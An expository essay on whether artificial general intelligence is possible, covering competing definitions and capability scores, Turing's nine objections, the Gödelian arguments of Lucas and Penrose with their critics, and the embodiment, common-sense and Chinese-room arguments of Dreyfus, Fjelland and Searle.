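# Whether artificial general intelligence is possible, and what supposing it is near shows about the arguments

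## What it means to say that AGI is possible or impossible

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do the range of cognitive tasks people can do, at least as well as they do, and can learn new ones. The word "general" distinguishes it from a chess program or a pocket calculator, which may beat everyone at one task and be useless at the next. The dispute over whether anyone could build such a machine dates from 1950, when the British mathematician Alan Turing took up the question "Can machines think?" *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and reports that Shane Legg, unaware of that paper, coined it again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel.

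Some people think nobody will ever build AGI, while others think it already exists. In September 2026, after OpenAI unveiled its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that "AGI has arrived" (Revell 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Marcus had a point about definitions, because much of the disagreement comes from how people define AGI.

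### How the choice of definition can decide the answer

Forrester, a research and advisory firm, agreed with Huang, and it did define AGI. Its lowest grade of AGI is a system that works effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. GPT-6 Astra meets that standard, but a machine that needs close supervision in a single domain is hardly general in the ordinary sense.

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in the journal Nature, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) start instead from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and conclude that such systems are already here. They grant that present language models do not form goals of their own, but reply that intelligence does not require autonomy.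 Daily Nous, a philosophy site, includes that passage in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a summary with readers' replies. The systems that Chen and colleagues accept as AGI would therefore fail the Charter's definition, whatever their test results, because it requires autonomy.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which has 33 authors including Marcus, is the most detailed attempt to quantify AGI. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its scoring is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. There are ten domains, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and working memory, each worth up to 10 points. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57.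 GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, 7 for reasoning, and 0 for long-term memory storage, which is the ability to keep learning from new experience.

Adding the ten scores lets strength in one domain make up for a complete absence in another, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that the total can overstate a system's competence. Under the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, GPT-5's zero in one domain would make its overall score 0. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the problem, writing that a system with a total of 90 and no long-term storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia.

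Burnell and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, propose testing a system on ten faculties without combining the results into a single total. They would give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education and report what share of those people the system outperforms on each faculty. They have not yet scored a real system. They include motor movements among the outputs a mind can generate, while Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skill. A program without a body could therefore reach 100 on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale and still fall short on Burnell and colleagues'.

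*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses five families of definition to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outdo a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim could be confirmed only under the family that counts performance on chosen tasks. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, and newer models have far exceeded some of the scores, so the individual verdicts are out of date, but the answer still depends on the definition. Forecasts also vary with the definition. Aguilera Briones cites expert medians of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years between targets that sound nearly alike.

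A definition of AGI can also be too strong to be useful. If AGI means a machine that can solve any problem, then it is impossible because some problems have no general method of solution, as Majumdar (2026) points out in *The Relativity of AGI*. Narrowing the class of problems until a machine can solve them all makes AGI possible only by definition, and the word "any" then adds nothing. People cannot solve every problem either, and *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) denies for a related reason that human intelligence is truly general. The definition at the start of this section requires only the human range, so a proof that no machine can do everything would not show that AGI in this sense is impossible.

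### Four claims that share the word "impossible"

A person who says AGI is impossible may mean logic or mathematics rules it out, as geometry rules out trisecting every angle with ruler and compass. Money and time would then make no difference. Test results do not support this claim, and they would refute it only by showing that a system is AGI. A critic can challenge the claim by finding a false premise or a gap in the proof. If the proof would also rule out human intelligence, something in it must be wrong.

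Someone can grant that physics permits AGI and still hold that engineers will never build it, perhaps because the brain is too intricate to copy and too obscure to understand. Evidence about engineering bears on this second claim, which weakens whenever people build a working system they do not understand. Turing already allowed for a machine whose makers could not satisfactorily describe how it worked, because they had used a largely experimental method. Today's large neural networks fit that description rather well, so the obscurity of the brain is a weaker reason for pessimism than it might seem.

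A weaker claim is that present methods will not reach AGI. Will Conner, replying to Chen and colleagues on Daily Nous, describes one reason for it: if general intelligence requires forming new goals in response to novel situations, then language models cannot attain it even in principle. Strong evidence against the claim would be a present method overcoming an obstacle that critics had named in advance. The claim needs a list of which methods count as "present", because otherwise its defenders can call every successful method new.

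The last claim is only about when AGI will arrive. A page on AGI scepticism on LessWrong, an online forum, quotes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter as saying that AGI might happen someday, but probably not "in the next couple of centuries". Such a view can be checked only if it gives a date. Rapid progress on the abilities still missing counts against it, and the arrival of AGI before that date refutes it.

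Anyone who believes that mathematics rules out AGI must also expect engineers to fail, present methods to fall short and every near date to pass without AGI. None of those outcomes would imply a mathematical barrier, and forty years of slow progress would be no evidence of one. If AGI arrived next year, the mathematical and engineering claims would both be false, along with any forecast of a long wait. The claim about present methods could still be true if the builders had used something new. Only the mathematical and engineering claims support an impossibility argument in the proper sense, which is an argument that nobody can ever build AGI.

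### What a computer can compute

The mathematical claim depends on an exact idea of what a machine can do, and Turing supplied one in 1936. A Turing machine is an imaginary device with an endless tape of squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of instructions. Each instruction applies when the machine is in a given state and reads a given symbol. The machine then writes a symbol, moves one square left or right, and enters a given state or stops. If the tape holds the number four as a row of four strokes, the machine can add one with two instructions, one to move right over each stroke and one to write a stroke on the first blank square and stop. With a longer table, the machine can do whatever an ordinary computer program does.

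In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the 1950 paper that opened the debate over thinking machines, Turing explains digital computers by comparing them to a "human computer", a person who must calculate by fixed rules from a book and has unlimited paper.

A problem is computable if some Turing machine gives the right answer in every case after finitely many steps. The best-known problem that is not computable is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Suppose a program H could always do this correctly. Then one could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. If it would, D runs forever, and otherwise D stops. When given its own text, D would therefore stop if and only if it runs forever, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

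The Church-Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, is the claim that a Turing machine can compute anything a person could work out by following a fixed step-by-step procedure. Nobody can prove it, because "step-by-step procedure" is an informal notion. The evidence for it is that logicians in the 1930s defined the notion precisely in several different ways, and all the definitions turned out to cover the same class of problems. The thesis applies only to people following rules. Whether everything a brain does is computable is a further question about physics and biology. An argument that mathematics forbids AGI usually depends on the claim that some human ability is not computable, and critics dispute that claim.

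A single Turing machine can imitate any other, given the other's table of instructions. Turing pointed out in 1950 that, speed aside, we do not need to design a new machine for each kind of calculation, because one digital computer with enough storage can do them all. The question about machines thus becomes a question about programs. But speed cannot always be ignored. A problem is intractable if a machine could solve it in principle but would need resources that grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem. A method that must try every combination of 100 yes-or-no choices has about 10^30 combinations to try, and each further choice doubles that number.

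### Turing's nine objections

Turing thought the question of whether machines can think was too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. This came true at most 25 years late. In a March 2025 test, judges took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, according to Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a digest of the Nature comment. Turing also listed nine objections to thinking machines, the first such catalogue in the debate.

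1. The theological objection: thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God has given to people and not to machines.
2. The "heads in the sand" objection: the consequences would be too dreadful, so let us hope that machines cannot think.
3. The mathematical objection: theorems of logic limit what any machine can answer, and the human mind escapes those limits.
4. The argument from consciousness: a machine that writes a sonnet without feeling anything is not the equal of a brain.
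5. Arguments from various disabilities: machines may do a great deal, but they will never have a sense of humour, learn from experience, or enjoy strawberries and cream.
6. Lady Lovelace's objection, from her memoir of 1842 on Charles Babbage's planned computer: a machine originates nothing and does only what people know how to order it to do.
7. The argument from continuity in the nervous system: nerve impulses vary smoothly, so a machine that works in separate steps cannot mimic them.
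8. The argument from informality of behaviour: no set of rules can tell a person what to do in every circumstance, so people are not machines.
9. The argument from extrasensory perception: people have telepathy and machines do not.

Of these objections, the one from telepathy has fared worst. Turing called the statistical evidence for telepathy "overwhelming" and the argument "quite a strong one", but later experimenters could not establish the effect. Some people still hold the theological objection as a matter of faith. Turing answered that an omnipotent God could give a soul to a machine. Dread of the consequences is more common now than in 1950, but it is not a reason to think the machines are impossible.

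People still raise the other six objections. Philosophers now base the mathematical objection mostly on Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal proof. Turing replied that nobody had shown the human intellect to be free of such limits, and that a person who outwits one machine has not outwitted all of them. The argument from consciousness is now usually the claim that language models handle words without understanding them. Turing's answer to the original argument was that by the same standard, applied strictly, nobody could conclude that other people think. This objection matters less if AGI is defined by tasks, because a machine that felt nothing could still meet the definition, unless some of the tasks require feeling.

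The objections from continuity and informality survive in arguments that the brain is too complex to model and that common sense does not reduce to rules. On continuity, Turing considered a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with smoothly varying quantities. A digital computer could not predict the exact answer the analyser would give for the value of π, but it could pass for the analyser by choosing among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities. This works for a test of conversation, but it is less clear whether an approximation is good enough for everything a mind does. On informality, Turing distinguished rules of conduct, which a person consciously follows, from laws of behaviour, which describe how a body responds. The lack of a complete set of rules of conduct does not show that there are no laws of behaviour.

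People who doubt that AGI is possible still most often list things they say machines cannot do, and they repeat Lady Lovelace's objection when they say that a language model only recombines its training text. Turing suspected that people make such lists because they have seen thousands of machines, each clumsy and good for one purpose, and conclude that all machines must be like that. This infers what is possible at all from what present methods can do. He proposed writing a program like a child's mind and teaching it, and he expected that the teacher would often be largely ignorant of what went on inside it. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view, and thought that the only satisfactory support would come from waiting and doing the experiment.

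### Supposing that AGI is near

The supposition exercise starts by assuming that AGI arrives by a stated near date. One then works out what would follow from its arrival, or what must already be true for it to arrive on time, and asks whether each result is plausible, regardless of whether it is welcome.

Suppose, for example, that AGI arrives by the end of 2028. By definition it can learn new tasks, so it must be able to retain what it learns from one month to the next. Someone must therefore have fixed, by that date, the deficit in long-term storage for which Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero. Doubters and believers could both assess whether that is plausible by looking at research on machine memory.

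## The argument from Gödel's theorem

If mathematics rules out AGI, then anyone who supposes that it arrives in 2028 is supposing a contradiction, and research on machine memory is irrelevant. The best-developed argument that mathematics does rule it out starts from a theorem that the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas used the theorem to argue that minds are not machines, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose produced new versions of the argument in 1989 and 1994. Most logicians reject all of these versions, though they disagree about where Penrose's 1994 version goes wrong.

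### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a precise language with axioms (its starting assumptions) and rules for deriving further statements from them. A computer must be able to check any proof in it. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms cover zero, "the next number", addition, multiplication and induction. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system is useless because, in ordinary logic, a contradiction implies every statement.

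Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that for every consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic, there is a statement of arithmetic that the system can neither prove nor disprove. Either the statement or its negation is true, so there is a truth the system cannot prove.

The proof turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers. It assigns each symbol a code number and combines the codes so that every formula, and every sequence of formulas, has its own number. A computer can then check by arithmetic whether number y encodes a proof, in a system F, of the formula with number x. Since F contains arithmetic, it can express both this relation and the statement "no number encodes a proof of formula x".

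The remaining step is to make a sentence refer to itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (1995) describes the usual method in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*. Diagonalising a formula with a blank in it means filling the blank with the formula's own code number. If U is the formula "no number encodes a proof in F of the result of diagonalising formula ___", and u is its code number, then putting u in the blank gives a sentence, G. G means that F has no proof of the result of diagonalising formula number u. Formula number u is U, and diagonalising U gives G, so G means that G itself has no proof in F.

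If F proved G, some number would encode the proof, F could verify this by calculation, and F would therefore also prove that G is false. A consistent system cannot prove both. So if F is consistent, it has no proof of G, and since that is what G means, G is true.

The later dispute is about the condition that F is consistent. The logician Solomon Feferman explains in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995) that F can itself prove "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent F cannot do. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

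### Lucas's argument

Lucas reasons as follows.

1. A machine has a finite number of parts, so it works from a fixed set of initial assumptions by a fixed set of types of operation.
2. We can write these down as axioms and rules. Whatever the machine can produce as true is then a theorem of a formal system.
3. If the system is consistent and includes arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
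4. We, standing outside the system, can see that the sentence is true.
5. So a mind can do something that this machine cannot, and the mind is not this machine.
6. The same holds for every machine that anyone proposes, so no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

An engineer might respond by giving the machine its Gödel sentence as an extra axiom. Lucas correctly answers that this makes a different machine, with a new Gödel sentence. Building in a routine that adds one Gödel sentence after another forever does not help either, because a finite rule generates the whole list, and the system with that rule has a Gödel sentence too. Lucas is also right to dismiss Turing's remark that a person can triumph over only one machine at a time. A mechanist, who thinks the mind is a machine, must hold that it is some particular machine, and one guaranteed difference between the mind and that machine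 would refute the proposal.

Even a successful argument would count less against AGI than it seems to. Lucas admits that the question the machine cannot answer is a "rather niggling" one, and a machine could fail it while doing nearly everything else that people do with their minds. He also allows that a very complex artefact might one day have a mind of its own, though he would not call it a machine, because nobody could work out its behaviour from its parts. This allows for artificial minds, but not for AGI on an ordinary digital computer, because every program on such a computer, however complex, is equivalent to a Turing machine.

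### Knowing that a system is consistent

The argument fails at step 4. Gödel's proof shows only that the sentence is true if the system is consistent, and the machine can prove this too. To do better than the machine, a person has to know that it is consistent. If the machine is a model of that person's own mind, the person has to know that their own reasoning is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines, in which case Gödel's theorem would not apply to them.

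Turing had made a related point when he wrote that people should not be very pleased at a machine's failures, because they often give wrong answers themselves. He distinguished errors of functioning, where a part breaks, from errors of conclusion, where a machine works as designed but still types something false. A machine that generalises from past observations must sometimes make errors of conclusion, and a mechanical mind could be fallible in the same way.

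Lucas replies that our inconsistencies are mistakes "rather than set policies". We drop a contradiction when we notice one, whereas an inconsistent system would prove anything. This makes it unlikely that people are crudely inconsistent, but it does not show that they are consistent. Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, which was deeply embedded in common-sense thinking and turned out to contain a contradiction. He falls back on the claim that we must assume our own consistency for thought to be possible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out that an assumption can be unavoidable and still false.

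Machines that correct themselves are another difficulty for Lucas. The logician Hartley Rogers had suggested a machine that adopts unproved conjectures as axioms and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. Lucas thought that Gödel's method would defeat this machine too, because it still follows rules. But Putnam (1995), in a review of Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind*, points out that Gödel's theorem does not apply to programs that can withdraw their earlier conclusions. A statement proved in a formal system stays proved, but the statements that a self-correcting program never withdraws need not be the theorems of any formal system.

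The philosopher Paul Benacerraf objected in 1967 that a person might be a machine whose program that person cannot identify. In his view, Lucas can conclude at most that either no formal system captures all human arithmetical ability, or one does and people cannot comprehend its specification. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help him find the Gödel sentence. They could, because writing out the sentence for a given program is routine, however long the program. But doing so would not show whether the program is consistent, and unless Lucas knows that it is, he does not know that the sentence is true.

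C. Whiteley's 1962 reply to Lucas shows that little follows from one reasoner's inability to assert a particular sentence. Its example is "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, yet nobody concludes that Lucas has a lesser kind of mind.

### Penrose's first argument

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), Penrose gave an argument much like Lucas's but based it on Turing's theorem about halting. *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) states it carefully, and Feferman restates that version. Suppose mathematicians use a procedure A to establish that computations never halt, and that whenever A halts on the pair of numbers (q, n), computation number q does run forever on input n. Running A on (n, n) depends only on n, so it is in the list of all computations, say as number k. Computation k on input k is therefore A running on (k, k). If A halted on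 (k, k), then computation k would run forever on input k, so A would both halt and run forever on (k, k). Therefore A never halts on (k, k), and we have established that computation k never halts on input k, which A cannot establish.

The reasoning is correct, but it requires us to know that A is sound, meaning that A never gives a wrong verdict. So Penrose concludes that human mathematicians "are not using a knowably sound algorithm" to find mathematical truth. Chalmers accepts this conclusion, which leaves open the possibility that mathematicians use a sound algorithm but cannot know that it is sound.

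Penrose thinks this is far-fetched, because an algorithm for mathematics would reduce to axioms and rules, and we would hardly rely on rules we found dubious. Putnam replies by imagining a program as long as the New York telephone book. We could write it down and still be unable to tell whether it outputs only correct proofs. Chalmers adds that a simulation of a brain would not divide into neat axioms and rules. If someone forced it into that form, a single "rule" might be about as complex as the whole system.

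In a reply to his critics, Penrose (1996) considers how an algorithm capable of advanced mathematics could have arisen. He finds it hard to see how natural selection could have produced one, since skill at advanced mathematics played no part in the survival of our remote ancestors. He thinks evolution favoured a general capacity for understanding, but that capacity could be computational too. He adds that if AI researchers produced such an algorithm by a learning procedure, they would at least know the procedure. But knowing how they trained a neural network would not by itself allow them to certify that everything it asserts is true.

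Like Penrose, Feferman considers a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but he finds that the Gödelian argument does nothing to strengthen that view. He corrected several technical errors in *Shadows of the Mind*, and Penrose accepted the corrections, but Feferman did not think the errors alone undermined the case. His deeper objection is to Penrose's claim that we know a system is sound by understanding what it is about and seeing that its axioms are true. Feferman regards this as highly problematic for set theory, which deals with enormous infinite collections. Logicians can instead prove that one system is consistent provided that another, more trustworthy one is, and most everyday mathematics needs only fairly weak systems. This gives good grounds for confidence, but not the certainty Penrose needs, because the confidence always depends on a further system.

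### "Suppose I am F"

*Shadows of the Mind* contains a second argument, which most reviewers missed. It does not require anyone to inspect a program and see that it is sound. Penrose's 1996 restatement has these steps.

1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that the formal system F captures every method of mathematical proof open to human beings in principle.
2. Human methods of proof are sound, so F is sound.
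3. Add the statement "I am F" to F, and call the result F′. On my supposition the added statement is true, so F′ is sound as well.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the Gödel sentence of F′ is true and F′ cannot prove it.
5. But I have just worked out that this sentence is true, using only my own methods and the supposition that I am F. Those are the resources of F′, so F′ can prove it.
6. Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other, so I am not F. Since F could be any formal system, no formal system captures my reasoning.

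Chalmers rejects the certainty about our own soundness in step 2. He adapts a theorem of the logician Martin Löb to show that such certainty leads to a contradiction whether or not the reasoner is a machine. The diagonal device lets us construct a sentence H that means "I do not believe H". If a reasoner that is aware of its own beliefs believed H, it would believe both that it does not believe H and that it does, which is a contradiction. The reasoner can follow this argument too. If it is certain that it never believes contradictions, it concludes that it does not believe H. But that is what H means, so it now believes H and has contradicted itself. An immaterial soul with the same certainty would contradict itself in the same way, so the contradiction in step 6 gives no particular reason to give up "I am F".

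Penrose replies by limiting the claim of soundness to statements that a given computation never halts. He imagines an oracle that announces all and only the truths of this kind and privately trusts itself. H is not a statement of this kind, so the oracle never has to announce it and no contradiction arises.

The oracle shows that a reasoner can trust itself in a limited field. It is still disputed whether the six steps survive the same limit, because they involve reasoning about truth and provability in general. In *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, Shapiro finds that the steps seem to need an unrestricted notion of truth, which makes the premises inconsistent. The usual restrictions either invalidate the reasoning or presuppose something that a mechanist can reject. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* similarly concludes that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formal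 version of the argument. A reworked version is sound in one theory of truth and provability, but it depends on a pathological feature.

### What does follow from the theorem

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel himself drew the weaker conclusion that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems it can never solve. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, makes this claim precise. Let K be the set of statements an idealised human mind could prove, and assume they are all true. Suppose some machine produces exactly the statements in K. The corresponding formal system proves no falsehoods, so it is consistent, and its Gödel sentence is true but outside K. The negation of that sentence is false, so it is also outside K, and even the idealised mind can never settle whether the sentence is true. Hence either no machine produces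 K, or some mathematical truths are outside K.

Gödel believed the first alternative but did not claim to have proved it. Koellner sets out axioms for truth, for provability in a formal system and for provability by the idealised mind, in a framework called EAT. Gödel's either-or statement is provable in EAT, but results by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson show that the first alternative by itself is not. EAT's axioms appear to include everything that Lucas's side assumes, so the argument needs a new premise.

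Penrose's second argument goes beyond EAT because it needs notions of truth and provability that apply to statements about truth and provability. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, Koellner (2018) builds a system called DTK for those notions, and Gödel's either-or statement is provable there as well. These results show that the incompleteness theorems, with the premises people have so far agreed to add, do not decide whether the mind is a machine.

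### Ideal minds and working mathematicians

These arguments are about what an ideal mind could do in principle, without the limitations and defects of actual minds. AGI only has to match actual people, who will prove finitely many theorems before they die out. Boyer argued in 1983 that a machine could therefore simulate all human output. Lucas answered that the issue is what a person could do, whatever they actually do. That is a fair defence of a thesis about minds, but it gives up the claim that no machine could match actual people. Penrose objects that a stored list of answers would be hopelessly large, and that whoever compiled it would need understanding. This is a good objection to a list, but it doesn't apply to a program that works the answers out.

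Penrose also expected that a computer without genuine understanding would, in most cases, "eventually be found out" under sensitive enough questioning. He did not believe that a computer-controlled robot could manage the easy, intelligent-sounding conversation of the imaginary robot in his book. Feferman held that machines could not share the understanding through which mathematicians find their proofs.

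The performance of machines has contradicted these predictions. Language models now converse well enough to pass for people in Turing's game. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture Paul Erdős had made in 1946, and that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. One can still maintain that such machines understand nothing, but if so, a machine can settle a problem that had been open for eighty years without understanding it.

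Proofs found by machines nevertheless neither support nor refute the claim about ideal minds. Gödel's theorem never ruled out machines proving theorems whose proofs can be written in a formal system. A consistent system of this kind still has a Gödel sentence that it cannot prove, however many famous conjectures machines settle within it. The claim about ideal minds concerns infinitely many statements, so it could be true or false whatever finite list of theorems machines or people prove.

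## The arguments from embodiment, common sense and understanding

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus expected computers to fail at things more ordinary than mathematics, such as following a conversation or guessing a riddle. His arguments concern what people do every day, so a machine that did the same things would be evidence against his arguments. John Searle, another American philosopher, argued that a computer could answer questions in perfect Chinese without understanding a word, and no test result could refute that claim.

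### Rules and relevance

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, hired Dreyfus in 1964 to evaluate its work on AI. Brey (2001) reports that the contact came through Dreyfus's brother Stuart, a computer specialist there. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In October 1960 the chess program Simon had helped to write lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice.

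The programs Dreyfus examined stored facts as symbols and manipulated them by rules. He agreed that this would work for logic, noughts and crosses, and word-by-word dictionaries, and he expected a little progress on chess and Go. But he thought no digital program could succeed at everyday activities such as using a natural language.

Dreyfus's main reason concerned relevance. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, its past performance and its jockey. But it might also matter that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. A program could never finish examining every fact that might matter, and if it ignored some by rule, it would sometimes miss the decisive one. Dreyfus thought people keep such possibilities on the fringes of consciousness and notice one when it matters.

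He saw a similar difficulty in planning. A planning program has to separate essential steps from inessential ones, and if it uses another program to do so, that program has the same problem. People escape this regress because they have needs, which often start as a vague dissatisfaction and become definite only when something relieves it.

Philosophers now usually call the difficulty about relevance the frame problem, a name they took from the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who used it in 1969 for a narrower problem. Suppose a program that reasons in logic is given the fact that a robot has moved a blue cup from a table to a shelf. It can deduce that the cup is on the shelf, but not that the cup is still blue or that the table is still standing. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 facts, a programmer might have to write nearly 100,000 statements about what each action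 does not change. Logicians have largely solved this version with a general rule that things stay as they are unless there is a reason to think otherwise. The rule does not help with horses, because a program would still have to work out which facts are reasons to think otherwise.

Dreyfus's argument assumes that a program must either examine each fact or exclude it by an explicit rule, but a language model does neither. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well. A mention of goldenrod can then change what the model predicts about an allergic horse, although no programmer wrote a rule about goldenrod. The model will sometimes miss a relevant fact, as an experienced gambler will.

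Dreyfus accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical system that processes information, and he did not claim that machines could never be intelligent. But he thought that in practice nobody knew the equations describing the brain, and that solving them would take far too long. He believed everyday intelligence would need a different sort of machine, and quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's idea of a computer "whose natural operation is in terms of patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". Neural networks fit Shannon's description rather well but run on ordinary digital computers, so Dreyfus was wrong to think that digital computers were the obstacle. He was right that writing rules for everyday life would not work.

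### Know-how, bodies and neural networks

Dreyfus expanded the report into a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), and republished it in 1992 as *What Computers Still Can't Do*, with a new introduction. According to *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), he was attacking the belief that human intelligence works by applying formal rules to discrete symbols. He contrasted this with know-how, skill that nobody can fully put into words.

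Fjelland (2020), in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*, illustrates know-how with an example from the scientist Michael Polanyi. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left turns the handlebar to the left, and so rides in a series of slight curves. For a given angle of tilt, the curvature of the path is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Cyclists do not know this rule, and knowing it would not make them ride better.

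Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus thought expertise in general was like this. Beginners follow explicit rules, while experts respond to the whole situation, and experts who try to state their rules usually fall back to a lower level of skill. This is a good argument against programming a computer by interviewing experts, but it does not show that a machine cannot ride a bicycle, because laws can govern a skill even if the skilled person never consults them. Turing had already distinguished such laws of behaviour from rules of conduct.

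In 1988, Dreyfus and Dreyfus extended the idea to common sense in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*. A child who plays with liquids and solids every day for several years may learn how typical ones behave and what to do with them without a theory of physics. If so, researchers who tried to write out common-sense physics as facts and rules were looking for something that does not exist. Neural networks learn from examples and need no such theory, so the brothers thought the networks deserved a chance, though perhaps only "a deserved chance to fail".

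Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus doubted that neural networks could generalise as people do, and Hubert repeated the doubt in his 1992 introduction to *What Computers Still Can't Do*. The sequence 2, 4, 8 can continue with 16 if each number doubles, or with 14 if the gaps grow by two. Most people share a sense of which continuation is reasonable, but a network must be given that sense or learn it. If its designer restricts the answers it can give, it has only the common sense that the designer built in for that context. The brothers argued that to learn from its own experience to generalise as people do, a network must share our needs, desires and emotions, have a humanlike body that can be injured, and pick up goals from a culture.

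A language model can acquire much of the human sense of what is reasonable without having had a body or a childhood. It learns from an enormous amount of text by people who do have bodies, needs and cultures, and trainers then reward it for the answers that people prefer.

### Computers that are not in the world

Dreyfus and his brother said only that neural networks had "a very long way to go". Fjelland goes further and concludes that AGI is impossible in principle. He grants that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, handles tacit knowledge, but only in an idealised world far from ordinary life.

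Fjelland's main addition to the case is an argument about causation. If A is correlated with B, then B is correlated with A, so the correlation cannot show which causes the other. To find out, someone has to change one and see whether the other changes. Fjelland argues that computers cannot do this because they have no bodies and are not in the world.

Yet Fjelland's own examples include people who learned about causes mostly by comparing data. Researchers linked smoking to lung cancer by comparing groups of people, since nobody could wait decades for an experiment. During a cholera epidemic in London, the physician John Snow suspected the water because one company's customers had 315 deaths per 10,000 households and another's had 37. Snow then intervened by sealing a suspect pump, but a computer could have made the comparison. A computer can intervene too, if someone connects it to a robot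 or laboratory equipment. Fjelland writes that computers will never have humanlike intelligence "as long as" they do not grow up, belong to a culture and act in the world. Engineers might meet those conditions, so they do not make humanlike intelligence in computers impossible in principle.

Fjelland also retells a story by the writer Theodore Roszak about a skilled psychiatrist whose patients have terrible nightmares and believe they are being watched by people who will hurt them. Despite treatment, they all get worse. The office turns out to be in Buchenwald, the Nazi concentration camp, which explains the patients' state better than any fact about their brains would. But a machine can know where an office is, so the story supports Fjelland only if using such knowledge requires sharing in human life.

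Fjelland cites a conversation with Mitsuku, a prize-winning chatbot, as evidence that computers lack understanding. He asked whose hand he would be holding if they shook hands. Mitsuku answered correctly and called the question dumb, but could not explain why it was dumb, though any child could. Fjelland concluded that computers cannot pass Turing's test because they do not understand. Language models now explain such things easily and do pass for people, so either they understand or the test does not require understanding.

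### The Chinese room

Searle took the view that it does not. His argument, from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), has these steps.

1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English.
2. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He uses the rulebook to find which symbols to pass back, going only by their shapes.
3. The rules are so good that his answers look exactly like a native speaker's.
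4. He still understands no Chinese.
5. He has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, which is to manipulate symbols according to their form.
6. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

According to the systems reply, the man, rulebook and symbols together understand Chinese, though the man alone does not. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese. This assumes that if he does not understand it, nothing inside him does. His opponents can deny that assumption. One computer can run two programs with different abilities, and a man who has memorised a program might likewise contain a system that understands Chinese even though he does not.

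The robot reply is closer to Dreyfus's view. It puts the computer in a robot with cameras and limbs, so that its symbol for "hamburger" is connected to real hamburgers. Searle answers that the cameras would only send more symbols into the room, and that the man inside could process them without knowing where they came from. He adds that anyone who makes this reply has conceded that manipulating symbols is not enough by itself for understanding. He is right about that, but if the connection to hamburgers gives the symbol its meaning, it may not matter that the man is unaware of it.

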